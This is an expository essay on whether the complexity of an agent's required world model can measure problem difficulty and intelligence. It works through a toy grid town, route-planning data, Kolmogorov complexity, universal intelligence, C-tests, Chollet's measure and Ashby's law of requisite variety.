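# How much of its world an agent must model: model complexity as a measure of problems and of intelligence

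## Maps, models and the size of a problem

In the study of artificial intelligence and animal behaviour, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some result. Thermostats, rats in mazes, chess programs and taxi drivers are all agents. Agents differ greatly in how much information they carry about their surroundings. A thermostat needs little more than one set temperature. A taxi driver who knows a city can work out where a turning leads before taking it. Information that can be used to predict the consequences of an agent's actions is called a *world model*.

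One proposal measures the difficulty of a problem by the complexity of the model an agent needs to solve it. The more complex the models its problems require, the more intelligent the agent. Complexity is measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 2 bits can single out one of four possibilities and 10 bits one of 1,024. The proposal matches ordinary judgement in clear cases. For example, keeping a room at 20 degrees requires a simpler model than driving across London, and is easier. Whether the proposal works in other cases depends first on what "the model an agent needs" means. The phrase can mean several things, which a small invented town can illustrate.

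### A town on a square grid

Sixteen junctions form a four-by-four grid. A street joins each junction to its neighbours to the north, east, south and west, making 24 streets in all. Roadworks have closed some streets, but every junction can still be reached. An agent may start at any junction and must drive to the station by the shortest open route.

The agent could use a table that lists which way to turn at each junction. There are four directions, so each entry takes 2 bits and the table takes 16 × 2 = 32 bits. (The entry for the station itself goes unused.) The agent looks up its junction, turns as listed, and repeats, so it needs no knowledge of streets. But the table only gives directions to the station. If the agent must be able to reach any junction on request, it needs 16 such tables, or 512 bits.

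The alternative is a 24-bit map, with one bit for each street to record whether it is open or closed. The map doesn't list turns, so the agent also needs a procedure for finding them. A simple procedure writes 0 at the starting junction, 1 at every junction one open street away, 2 at every unmarked junction one open street further on, and so on until it reaches the destination. Following the numbers back down from the destination gives the shortest route. The same map works for every start and destination.

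| What the agent stores | 4 × 4 junctions | 100 × 100 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Table of turns, one destination | 32 bits | 20,000 bits |
| Tables of turns, all destinations | 512 bits | 200,000,000 bits |
| Map of open streets, without the search procedure | 24 bits | 19,800 bits |

With *n* rows of *n* junctions, one table takes 2*n*² bits, the full set takes 2*n*⁴, and the map takes 2*n*(*n* − 1). For a single destination, the table and the map are nearly the same size. The map saves space because there are many destinations. The full set of tables is about 21 times the size of the map in the small town and about 10,000 times in the large one.

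The search procedure also needs storage, say 4,000 bits, the length of a very short program. In the small town, the map and procedure together then take 4,024 bits, while the full set of tables takes only 512. The map and procedure are smaller than the full set only in towns of at least seven rows of seven. In the large town, the procedure adds little. The map and procedure take 23,800 bits, compared with 20,000 for one table, 40,000 for two and 200 million for the full set. The agent can also reuse the procedure in another town, where it needs only a new map.

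A map takes more computation to use than a table. Reading a turn from a table takes one step, while searching the map of the large town may require marking all 10,000 junctions. Engineers who build route planners face the same choice between storage and computation on a larger scale. The survey *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) compares methods on the road network of Western Europe, which has 18.0 million junctions and 42.5 million one-way links. Storage is in gibibytes (GiB), each about 8.6 billion bits.

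| Method | Storage | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the plain map (Dijkstra's algorithm) | 0.4 GiB | none | 2.2 seconds |
| Search with added shortcuts (contraction hierarchies) | 0.4 GiB | 5 minutes | 110 microseconds |
| Stored distances to selected junctions (hub labels) | 18.8 GiB | 37 minutes | 0.56 microseconds |
| Full table | 1.2 million GiB | 145.5 hours | 0.06 microseconds |

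The last row is an estimate, since the table would need more than a petabyte of working memory. All the figures are for finding the length of a route; listing its turns takes some extra storage. For an average query, the plain search examines 9.3 million junctions, while the version with shortcuts (precomputed links that skip minor junctions) examines 280.

So a planner can run 20,000 times as fast with almost no extra storage, which the bare grid example would not suggest. This gain depends on a regularity in the environment, here the road network, that the model can exploit. *Lower Bounds in the Preprocessing and Query Phases of Routing Algorithms* (2015) points out that one can construct networks on which such methods run no faster than the plain search. Real road networks seem to be easier, and researchers conjecture that this is because in any region a few junctions lie on all the long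 shortest routes.

A map is also easier to keep up to date. When a street closes, one bit of the map changes, but a set of tables may need changes in many places. Recomputing the tables for Western Europe would take an estimated six days.

### The basic terms

The town illustrates the field's vocabulary. A *state* is a complete description of everything in the environment that matters to the task at one moment. Because the closures are fixed, the state here is the junction where the agent stands. A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action, given its observations and goal. Each table is a policy for one destination. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. In the town they are all 0 or 1, but a drawbridge that is up one time in ten would change the probabilities for crossing it to 0.9 and 0.1, and the map would have to store a number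 there instead of a bit. *Planning* means choosing actions by working out their consequences in a model before acting, as the marking procedure does.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out these notions in general form. Zhu lets a policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions, because what an agent sees at one moment may not reveal the state. Zhu also remarks that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world.

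This is literally true in the grid town. For two neighbouring junctions, the table entry for getting from one to the other is the street between them if that street is open, and some other turn if it is closed. Twenty-four look-ups in the full set of tables therefore recover the whole map. The tables' 512 bits contain a world model in scattered form, but they carry no more information about the town than the map's 24 bits. Any statement of size must therefore specify what is being counted. The figures in this section count length, meaning the number of bits a table or map takes up when written out in full.

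### Three sizes that come apart

The size of the *environment* is how much there is to know about it. For the large town, this is 19,800 bits for the streets alone and far more with the shop fronts and potholes included. The *required model* is the smallest model that lets an agent do a given task to a given standard. The *possessed model* is the one the agent contains, which may be larger or smaller than the required one.

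Suppose that every street in the large town is open and that signs at each junction give its row and column. An agent can then reach any of the 10,000 junctions by driving along its row until the column matches and then along the column. It needs to know little more than that the grid is complete. If it carries the 19,800-bit map anyway, its model is far larger than the task requires. If the agent only ever drives from one corner of this town to the opposite one, a list of 198 turns, or 396 bits, is enough. If the council puts up a signpost to the station at every junction, an agent driving to the station doesn't need even a list, because the information is in the town.

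The model an agent needs also depends on what counts as success. An agent that only has to reach every junction of the small town, by any route, needs to know just 15 open streets that join all 16 junctions without a loop. There are 100,352 ways to pick such a set from the 24 streets, so 17 bits are enough to name one. An agent that must always take the shortest route has to know about all 24 streets. Likewise, according to *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, a real route planner can ignore forbidden and slow turns if it only has to estimate travel times, but it needs them for driving directions. Including them raised the storage for contraction hierarchies from 0.60 GiB to 1.09 or 3.14 GiB, depending on the encoding.

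The size of the model needed also depends on the time allowed for an answer. If a user will wait three seconds, 0.4 GiB is enough for Western Europe. If the answer must come within a microsecond, the most compact method in the survey's comparison that is fast enough takes 5.4 GiB. A claim about how large a model a problem requires is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the goals, the standard and the time allowed.

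The proposal measures problems and intelligence by the model a task requires, which is much more plausible than using the size of the environment or the model an agent has. If the size of the environment set the difficulty, an ant crossing a forest would be solving a problem as large as the forest. A hard disk with the street plans of every city would be more intelligent than any taxi driver if intelligence depended on the model an agent has. Under the proposal, intelligence is the ability to handle tasks that nobody could handle with a small model. Several formal measures of intelligence try to make this idea exact.

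Finding the shortest round trip that visits every junction in the town requires the same map as finding the shortest way to the station, but far more search. Most people would call the round trip the harder problem, yet the two are equally hard if difficulty is measured by the size of the required model. A defender of the proposal can reply that model complexity is one component of difficulty and computation is another. That seems right, but it gives up the claim that model complexity measures the difficulty of a problem as a whole.

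### What maps leave out

The comparison between models and maps is older than research on artificial intelligence. The Polish-American engineer Alfred Korzybski gave it its best-known form in a 1931 lecture and in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933). He said that a map is not the territory but that, "if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory", which makes it useful. People usually quote only the first part. Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east, and a map that placed Paris between the other two would lead a traveller astray. Structure here means relations. In the grid town the relation is "joined by an open street", and the 24 bits record only that relation.

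*Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay by a map scholar, reprints the original passages and traces how later writers, beginning with S. I. Hayakawa in 1939, dropped the point about structure. It also criticizes Korzybski and his followers for treating every map as a guide for travel, which many maps are not. This is a fair criticism of their account of maps, but it weakens the comparison with agents less, because that comparison is about how information guides action.

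A model that is part of the world it describes must include itself if it is to leave nothing out. In 1899, the philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfectly exact map of England drawn on English ground. Because the map is part of England, it must contain a picture of itself, which must contain another, without end. Agents face a similar problem because they are part of the environment they model. If it takes 24 bits to describe the town's streets and the agent's memory holds 24 bits, then the town and agent together have 48 bits that can vary, and the memory cannot record every combination.

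In a passage by Lewis Carroll, reprinted in The Paris Review, Mein Herr describes a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight, so the people "now use the country itself, as its own map". In Jorge Luis Borges's one-paragraph story *On Exactitude in Science* (1946), an empire makes a map of its own size, which later generations leave to decay. Such a map is complete but useless, because consulting it is as much work as consulting the land. Using the country as its own map is workable, and an agent that follows signposts does this. But the agent lacks foresight, since it has to drive to a distant street to find out whether it is open.

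Useful maps leave things out, and what they leave out depends on their purpose. The mathematician Eric Temple Bell wrote in 1933, in a passage that the same essay reprints, that road maps, geological maps and sociological maps can all cover one territory, but each is useless for the purposes of the others. Cartographers call the removal of detail *generalisation*. (In the study of learning systems, the word means doing well on goals, environments or data not met in training.) *Scale and Generalization* (Raposo, 2017) lists the operations, which include selecting some features and rejecting others, straightening winding lines, merging neighbouring areas, and exaggerating a symbol or moving it aside. London's Tube map simplifies the geometry of the lines to make them easy to read. An expressway that a navigation system stores as two one-way lines becomes a single line on a printed sheet. Simplification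 can also distort measurements. For example, straightening the outline of Tennessee changes the area that a computer calculates for the state.

Raposo separates the removal of detail to save storage and computation from changes that make a map legible. Only the saving of storage and computation has a clear counterpart in an agent, which has no eyes to strain over its own model. This limits what one can take from the best-known numerical rule in the field, which Töpfer and Pillewizer published in 1966. Jiang, Liu and Jia (2011), in *Scaling of Geographic Space as a Universal Rule for Map Generalization*, give it as

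*N*(new) = *N*(source) × √(*M*(source) / *M*(new)),

where *N* is the number of objects on a map and *M* the number after the colon in its scale. From 1:25,000 to 1:100,000 the ratio is one quarter, its square root is one half, and the new map keeps about half the objects. It has to fit them into a sixteenth of the paper. The rule is empirical, as *The Fractal Nature of Maps and Mapping* (2014) stresses, and it summarises what trained cartographers do.

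It gives the number of objects to keep but not which ones. Jiang and colleagues offer a rule for choosing them. They rank streets by how many others each one meets, keep those above the average, and repeat. Applied to Sweden, this reduced 166,479 streets to 47,021, then to 14,382, and after eight rounds to 6. But they concede that geometric rank is only a stand-in for importance, since a very small town may matter more than a large one, for instance because somebody important came from there.

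Halving the map of the small town shows how far such rules are from giving a required model. The halved map keeps 12 of the 24 streets, but joining 16 junctions takes at least 15, so a driver who relies on the map alone cannot get from every junction to every other, whichever 12 are kept. A driver who only ever visits two neighbouring junctions needs just one street. The number of streets each driver needs does not depend on the map's scale.

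### A map without a reader

The comparison between paper maps and agents fails because a map has a separate reader. The reader works out where they are on the map, chooses a route, knows that a blue line is a river, and replans if a bridge is closed. None of this is in the map. An agent has no reader inside it, so some part of the agent must do what the reader would have done.

Zhu sorts the work by whether the agent can see the state and whether it knows how the environment responds to its actions. An agent that has both the map and its own position only has to plan, though it may have to do so more than once. In one common method, model predictive control, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again using what it has just observed.

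If the agent has the map but cannot see which junction it is at, it faces the problem of *localisation*, working out its position on a known map. Suppose that all 24 streets are open, that the agent has a compass, and that at each junction it sees only which streets lead away. It starts at a junction with streets in all four directions, so it must be at one of the four inner junctions of the 16. It then drives one street east. Two of the four possible starting points would put it at the edge of the town, where no street leads further east. If it still sees a street to the east, it can rule those two out. Driving one street north then separates the remaining two in the same way.

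The general method, which engineers call filtering, replaces the list of candidates with probabilities. After each action the agent updates its belief in every state *s*:

new belief in *s* ∝ P(observation | *s*) × Σ P(*s* | *s*′, action) × old belief in *s*′,

where the sum runs over all the states *s*′ in which it may have been before. The sum is the prediction, moving the candidates across the map, and the first factor is the correction by what the agent sees.

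All this requires *memory*, which is what an agent carries from one moment to the next. Storing a known position in the large town takes 14 bits. A list of possible positions, with one bit for each junction, takes 10,000 bits, about half the size of the map.

An agent without a map has to learn, and it can do so in two broad ways. It can drive around and record which streets are open, which control engineers call system identification. Or it can learn by trial and reward which turns lead to the station, without making a separate record of the streets. Researchers call this model-free reinforcement learning, and it produces something like the table of turns.

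Counting the bits in a map therefore leaves out much of what an agent needs to reach the station. An agent may have all 24 bits right and still not arrive because it has mistaken its position or searched badly. A trained neural network with a good map inside it can get lost in this way.

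## Measures of intelligence and difficulty that count complexity

The map of the 100 × 100 town takes 19,800 bits even if every street is open and one sentence would describe the whole town. To compare problems in general, researchers need a count that does not depend on how the information is laid out. They usually use the length of the shortest computer program that produces the information.

### The shortest program

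The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string:

*K*(*x*) = min { *l*(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* },

where *l*(*p*) is the length of program *p* and *U* is the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a trillion zeros in a row. The string is very long, but a program that prints 0 in a loop is short, so the complexity is low. Most strings have no such program. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits and fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits.

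In the large town with no closures, the complexity of the map is perhaps a few hundred bits. If the closures follow no pattern, no program that prints the map is much shorter than the map. The full set of tables has nearly the same complexity as the map, because a program can print every table by searching the map. Kolmogorov complexity therefore counts the information in a model however wastefully an agent stores it, and does not count running time.

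The choice of computer has a limited effect on a string's Kolmogorov complexity. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with an interpreter, so the complexities measured on two computers differ by at most the length of an interpreter. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that this difference becomes relatively small for long strings. But an interpreter may take thousands of bits, which is large relative to a short string, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the small town's 24-bit map means very little.

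### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their set-up, the environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent sends back actions. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, and *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a 30-bit program counts about a millionth as much as one with a 10-bit program.

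This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent in an unknown environment constantly has to choose between explanations that fit the same observations, and the weighting favours agents that try simple ones first.

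The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that records which action brought reward after each observation ranks above one that acts at random. An agent that also remembers earlier steps ranks higher, because in some simple environments the reward comes from alternating between two actions. An agent that looks two steps ahead ranks higher still, since it will climb a playground slide for no immediate reward to collect a larger one on the way down. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below all these learners because it can only play chess.

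Memory and planning therefore raise the score, as the proposal would predict. But universal intelligence gives any simple environment more weight than any complex one, whereas the proposal treats success at problems that need complex models as the mark of intelligence. Universal intelligence also measures the complexity of the environment, which may have little to do with the complexity of the model an agent needs. Legg and Hutter recognised this, describing a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. They agree that people naturally call a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. They still weight by the environment's complexity, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the world and not to ways of getting reward.

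How far simple environments dominate the total depends on how the reference computer encodes programs. Each complex environment has a tiny weight, but there are a great many of them. Suppose that programs consist of 4-bit characters, that one of the 16 characters marks the end, and that every program is a different environment. All programs of *m* characters together have weight 15^(*m*−1)/16^*m*, which falls by one sixteenth with each added character. Half the total weight lies on programs of up to about 44 bits. With 12-bit characters, half lies on programs of up to about 34,000 bits. Hernández-Orallo (2014) works through examples of this kind in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* and concludes that the weighting can yield virtually any measure of performance, depending on the reference computer. This seems a more serious problem for universal intelligence than the preference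 for simplicity, since two researchers using different reference computers could both apply the formula correctly and rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Difficulty as the shortest good solution

Hernández-Orallo proposes to measure the difficulty of a task by its solution instead:

difficulty(μ) = min { *L*(π) : E[*R*(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }.

Here *L*(π) is the length in bits of a policy π, E[*R*] is its expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the shortfall the examiner will tolerate. Difficulty is then the length of the shortest policy that does the task well enough. This is the formal measure closest to the proposal. It counts the description length of everything the agent needs to act, including any search procedure as well as its model of the world.

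The large town shows how this differs from the complexity of the environment.

| Task in the 100 × 100 town | Complexity of the environment | Shortest acceptable policy |
|---|---|---|
| No closures, any destination | a few hundred bits | a few hundred bits |
| Closures without a pattern, a signpost to the station at every junction | nearly the whole map | a few hundred bits or less |
| Closures without a pattern, shortest route to any destination | nearly the whole map | nearly the whole map |

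In the last row, any policy implicitly contains the map, as the full set of tables does, so no policy can be much shorter than the map.

The definition also implies that an agent must be at least as large, in bits, as the difficulty of any task it solves. An 80-bit policy must fail every task whose difficulty is above 80, because any task it could solve would have a difficulty of 80 or less. A very large agent may still fail the easiest tasks. For an overall score, Hernández-Orallo suggests giving every level of difficulty at least equal weight. With equal weights, an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2*h* scores twice as much as one that solves everything only up to *h*.

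The approach goes back to the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. Like some IQ tests, it consists of letter series to continue. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves one series that runs backwards through the alphabet with another that skips every second letter. The designers rejected any series that another rule of similar length would continue differently. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice.

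The C-test uses a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the mathematician Leonid Levin devised:

*Kt*(*x*) = min { *l*(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*) },

where *t*(*p*) is the number of steps that program *p* takes. A million steps add 20 bits. The formula comes from a method of blind search that tries all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. This search reaches program *p* after at most about 2^*l*(*p*) × *t*(*p*) steps, and the logarithm of that number is *l*(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*). *Kt* therefore measures the work of finding a solution as well as its length. Computing it takes a great deal of work too. To establish the complexity of one 15-symbol program, the designers had to run more than 2 trillion programs.

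People did worse on the C-test as difficulty rose. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that scores also correlated highly with results on an ordinary IQ test. The published results rate difficulty from 1 to 8, and people very rarely succeeded at 8. (This scale evidently differs from the complexities above, where even a, d, g, j counts as 9.) Hernández-Orallo calls the results preliminary. They suggest that complexity is one source of difficulty for people, at least in puzzles that need no exploration.

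In the C-test the solver has to find the program that generates the series, so the environment and the solution have the same complexity. The human results therefore cannot show which of the two makes a problem hard. Legg and Hutter present universal intelligence as the extension of the C-test to interactive tasks, while Hernández-Orallo argues that the proper extension counts the complexity of the policy.

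Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, rebuilt the test for language models. The reference computer is now a language model, and the length of a description is the negative logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to its words. This lets the items draw on common knowledge. For example, one item lists Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the series continues with the next Mediterranean country going clockwise. The difficulty of an item is the length of the shortest hint that lets the reference model continue the series, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model uses to do so. The hint "Month names reversed" is 39 bits long, and the longest hint, pseudocode about words from *A Christmas Carol*, is 367 bits.

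Twelve language models attempted the 51 items that passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference. Difficulty and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.79. For the strongest of the twelve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190 bits. This is good evidence that an examiner can predict difficulty from description length before anyone has solved an item. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because leaving out the time term changes the correlation only to −0.78, and the improbability of the visible part of the series alone gives −0.68. The difficulty in bits also depends on the reference model. The smaller Qwen3-8B could certify only 32 items, and it gave many of them a higher difficulty because hints that were enough for the larger model did not work for it.

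### What a prediction costs and what it yields

*Statistical complexity*, also called forecasting complexity, measures memory instead of description length. It is how much an agent must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. To find it, one groups all pasts that lead to the same prediction. The agent only has to know which group its own past belongs to. The statistical complexity *C* is the entropy of the groups, which is the average number of bits needed to name one. The information gained, *E*, is the reduction in uncertainty about the future. The ratio *E*/*C*, called the *predictive efficiency*, cannot exceed 1.

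Suppose that someone tosses 100 fair coins and then one more coin, whose chance of heads equals the share of heads among the hundred. After 55 heads, the last coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time. A full record of the tosses takes 100 bits, but only the number of heads matters. That number is usually close to 50, and its entropy is about

*C* ≈ ½ log₂(2π*e* × 25) ≈ 4.4 bits.

An agent that knows nothing of the first hundred coins faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the last. If the chance of heads is ½ + *d*, with *d* small, the uncertainty is about 1 − (2/ln 2)*d*² bits. The average of *d*² over many repetitions is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, so the count of heads yields

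*E* ≈ 2.885 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.007 bits.

The agent has to track 4.4 bits to gain 0.007 bits, an efficiency of less than 0.2 per cent. For a light that alternates between on and off at each step, the efficiency is 100 per cent, because one bit of memory predicts one bit perfectly.

How much the agent must remember depends heavily on the standard of success. If it must state the exact odds, it has to know how many of the hundred coins were heads. If it only has to guess heads or tails, it needs a single bit, for which side was ahead, and it will be right 54 per cent of the time. If its forecast may fall short of the best possible one by 0.01 bits, it can always give even odds and needs to remember nothing.

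The size of the required model is therefore a poor guide to how useful the model is. An agent that keeps the 4.4 bits has mastered the more complex problem but forecasts barely better than one that keeps none.

### Skill and the price of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The argument is that enough built-in knowledge or enough practice can produce skill at any single task, so skill alone says little about intelligence. The measure takes the shortest adequate solution to a task and compares three quantities. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of that solution which the training material leaves open. *Priors* are the share that the system already contains at the start, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. Leaving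 out the weights and the averaging over tasks,

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Suppose two agents can find every shortest route in the small town. One was built with the map already in it. The other saw half the streets, noticed a pattern in the closures and worked out the rest. They have the same skill and may now have the same map, but the second scores much higher on Chollet's measure.

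Chollet also published ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC became far better known than the formula. According to Hernández-Orallo, the test does not use the formula. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by human performance. AI systems have since saturated several versions, which forced a complete redesign, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) uses interactive, game-like tasks. A system's ARC score is not enough to calculate the value of Chollet's formula, which also requires knowing how much of each solution the system's training had already supplied.

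### An ant and a giant table

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant keeps only a rough sense of where home lies and goes round obstacles as it meets them. The complexity of the path comes from the beach, so a measure of intelligence based on the complexity of behaviour would rate the ant far too highly.

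This example doesn't refute the proposal, because the proposal counts the smallest model that is enough for the task, and the ant needs only a small one. *K*(path) is large, but the complexity of the path given the beach is at most the length of the ant's rule plus its start and destination.

Simon went further and suggested that people, too, are quite simple, and that their behaviour looks complex mainly because their environment is. To make this plausible, Simon counted much of what people remember as part of their environment. A taxi driver's knowledge of London would then be part of the environment, and the driver's model would be little more than a way of searching that knowledge. The proposal instead counts the contents of memory as part of the agent. The mathematics doesn't determine where to draw the line between agent and environment, but that choice largely determines the taxi driver's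 measured intelligence.

In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that behaviour alone can show intelligence. He described a machine with a table that lists a sensible reply at every point of every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. But few people would call it intelligent, because it only looks up its replies.

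The table is also enormous. If the judge types 1,000 characters in all, and each carries about one bit, which is roughly Claude Shannon's estimate for English, the table needs about 2^1000, or 10^301, entries. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. Block's example, like the hard disk full of street plans, therefore counts against measuring intelligence by the model an agent possesses.

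It is less damaging to the version that uses the required model, although that version must rate the machine the same as a person who converses equally well. Legg and Hutter accept the same result for their own measure. They do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

A defender of the proposal can add a limit on size. A rule stays the same length however many answers it produces, while a list grows with every answer. Hernández-Orallo uses this difference to exclude any letter series that has no description shorter than a list of its terms. Likewise, a machine of ordinary size that converses well for an hour cannot be using Block's table. It must contain something much more compact, which is the kind of model the proposal is about.

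### Chess and Go

The rules of chess are a complete model of the game because they determine what follows from every move. They are also short enough that, in the early 1980s, a chess program for the Sinclair ZX81 home computer fitted nearly all of them and an opponent into 672 bytes, or 5,376 bits. The rules of Go are simpler, yet the full board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. In both games, a player can know exactly how the environment works and still play badly.

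Difficulty cannot be the length of the shortest acceptable policy, because perfect Go would then be easier than finding the shortest routes in the 100 × 100 town. A short program could play perfect Go by searching every line of play to the end. Legg and Hutter make a related point about chess, which they say can "be largely reduced to brute force search" and so is less informative about intelligence than people once thought.

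Levin's *Kt* counts running time, but only its logarithm, so it helps little in this case. A search that takes one step for every legal position in Go adds only log₂(2 × 10^170) ≈ 566 bits. The total is still well below the size of the town's map, although the search would outlast the universe. Difficulty measured by *Kt* also no longer shows how large an agent must be because, as Hernández-Orallo notes, a very short policy can succeed at a task of very high difficulty by taking an enormous number of steps.

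A time limit works better. A Go player with one minute per move cannot search to the end of the game, so they need stored knowledge about which positions are promising. A fast route planner needs extra storage for the same reason. Under a time limit, the smallest model sufficient for expert Go may be very large, which agrees with the ordinary judgement that Go is difficult. But the faster the computer, the smaller this model can be. Difficulty in this sense therefore depends on the time and computing power available as well as on the rules of the game.

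### A quantity nobody can compute

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is greater than some number *N*. *N* can be larger than the length of the second program, because writing down a large number takes few digits. The second program would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print, so the first program cannot exist.

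Researchers can find a short model for a task, but they usually cannot show that no shorter one exists, so their estimates of the required model's length are upper limits. In the new C-test, the automatic search similarly missed simpler readings of three of the 51 items. One of these items used only the last digit of each Fibonacci number, but every number shown was below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci numbers fitted just as well. Without the faulty items, the correlation between difficulty and accuracy strengthens to −0.84.

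Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no finite set of tests can confirm that a given sequence is random. They keep the definition and improve the tests. This is a fair defence of Kolmogorov complexity as an ideal, but it does not help determine how large a model a particular task needs. Counting is more useful for that. If an agent must behave differently in each of *N* possible towns, it needs at least log₂ *N* bits to tell them apart, whatever program it runs.

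### Having a model and building one

A satellite navigation system is competent at its task, finding good routes in every city in its database, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Many people reserve the word intelligence for the ability to become competent at something new. Competence also depends on things outside the mind. A driver whose car has broken down can reach fewer junctions but is no less intelligent.

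A program can do well at a task because its programmers understood the problem and built the result into the program. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reports that in 2003 Pritam Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that did relatively well on many IQ tests. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if somebody changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

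Changing the task can meet this objection to the proposal. If an agent must find its way in towns it has never seen, a stored map of one town is no use. It needs a procedure for making maps and some empty memory to hold them. But such a procedure can be much shorter than a map. This creates a new problem, because the better an agent is at building models, the less it may need to contain at the start.

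The extreme case is AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. It considers every program that could explain its experience so far, gives the shorter ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. One equation defines it, so its description is very short, but no computer can run it because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity.

A 2006 paper by Shane Legg gives an argument for the proposal that applies to learners a computer can run. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, one can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its answer. The predictor is wrong every time, but a program only slightly longer than the predictor generates the whole sequence. So a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more, which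 means that general ability, in this sense, requires a large program.

The argument relies on sequences that may take extremely long to compute. A short predictor is enough if it only has to learn sequences from programs of up to *n* bits that produce each new bit within a fixed time. It runs all the candidate programs, discards those that disagree with the sequence so far, and predicts whatever the majority of the rest predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the predictor makes at most *n* mistakes. The program that remains may be *n* bits long, so the resulting model can be large even though the predictor that finds it is short.

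The drawback is again the amount of computation, since with *n* = 100 there are about 2.5 × 10^30 candidates to run. A learner that has to answer within a reasonable time cannot try them all, so it must start with some knowledge of which ones are worth trying.

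## Theorems from control theory: must a regulator model its system?

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping something in a wanted condition, such as a room at 20 degrees or an aircraft on course. A *regulator* is the device or creature that keeps it there. A regulator is an agent with one standing goal, so it is a simple case in which to look for a proof that success requires a model. A well-known theorem from 1970, which grew out of earlier work on how many responses a regulator needs, seems to provide one.

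### Counting responses

A dial has eight positions, 0 to 7, and its pointer should stay at 0. A disturbance pushes the pointer clockwise by 0 to 7 steps, and a regulator then turns it back, but only by 0, 2, 4 or 6 steps. The regulator can undo every even push, but after an odd push the pointer ends at 1 at best, so with four responses to eight disturbances, two outcomes remain.

No other way of matching responses to disturbances would leave fewer than two final positions. Two different disturbances that meet the same response leave the pointer in different places, so a given final position can occur at most once for each response, or four times in all. Eight disturbances therefore need at least 8/4 = 2 final positions. In bits, the variety of the disturbances is 3 and that of the responses is 2, so the variety of the final positions is at least 3 − 2 = 1.

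The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, and set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits, and K is whatever variety the system absorbs by itself. If a stiff spring merged the eight pushes into four before the regulator acted, K would be 1 bit and four responses could be enough.

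The law assumes that no single response brings two disturbances to the same outcome. A clamp that pulls the pointer to 0 from any position breaks this assumption, because that one response counters all eight disturbances.

The law also sets a minimum for the variety of a regulator's responses, which is different from the number of bits in its model. A regulator that turns the pointer back as far as it was pushed follows one short rule, however many positions the dial has. If there were no pattern to which response corrected which disturbance, the regulator would need a table of 8 × 3 = 24 bits. The law requires 3 bits of variety in both cases.

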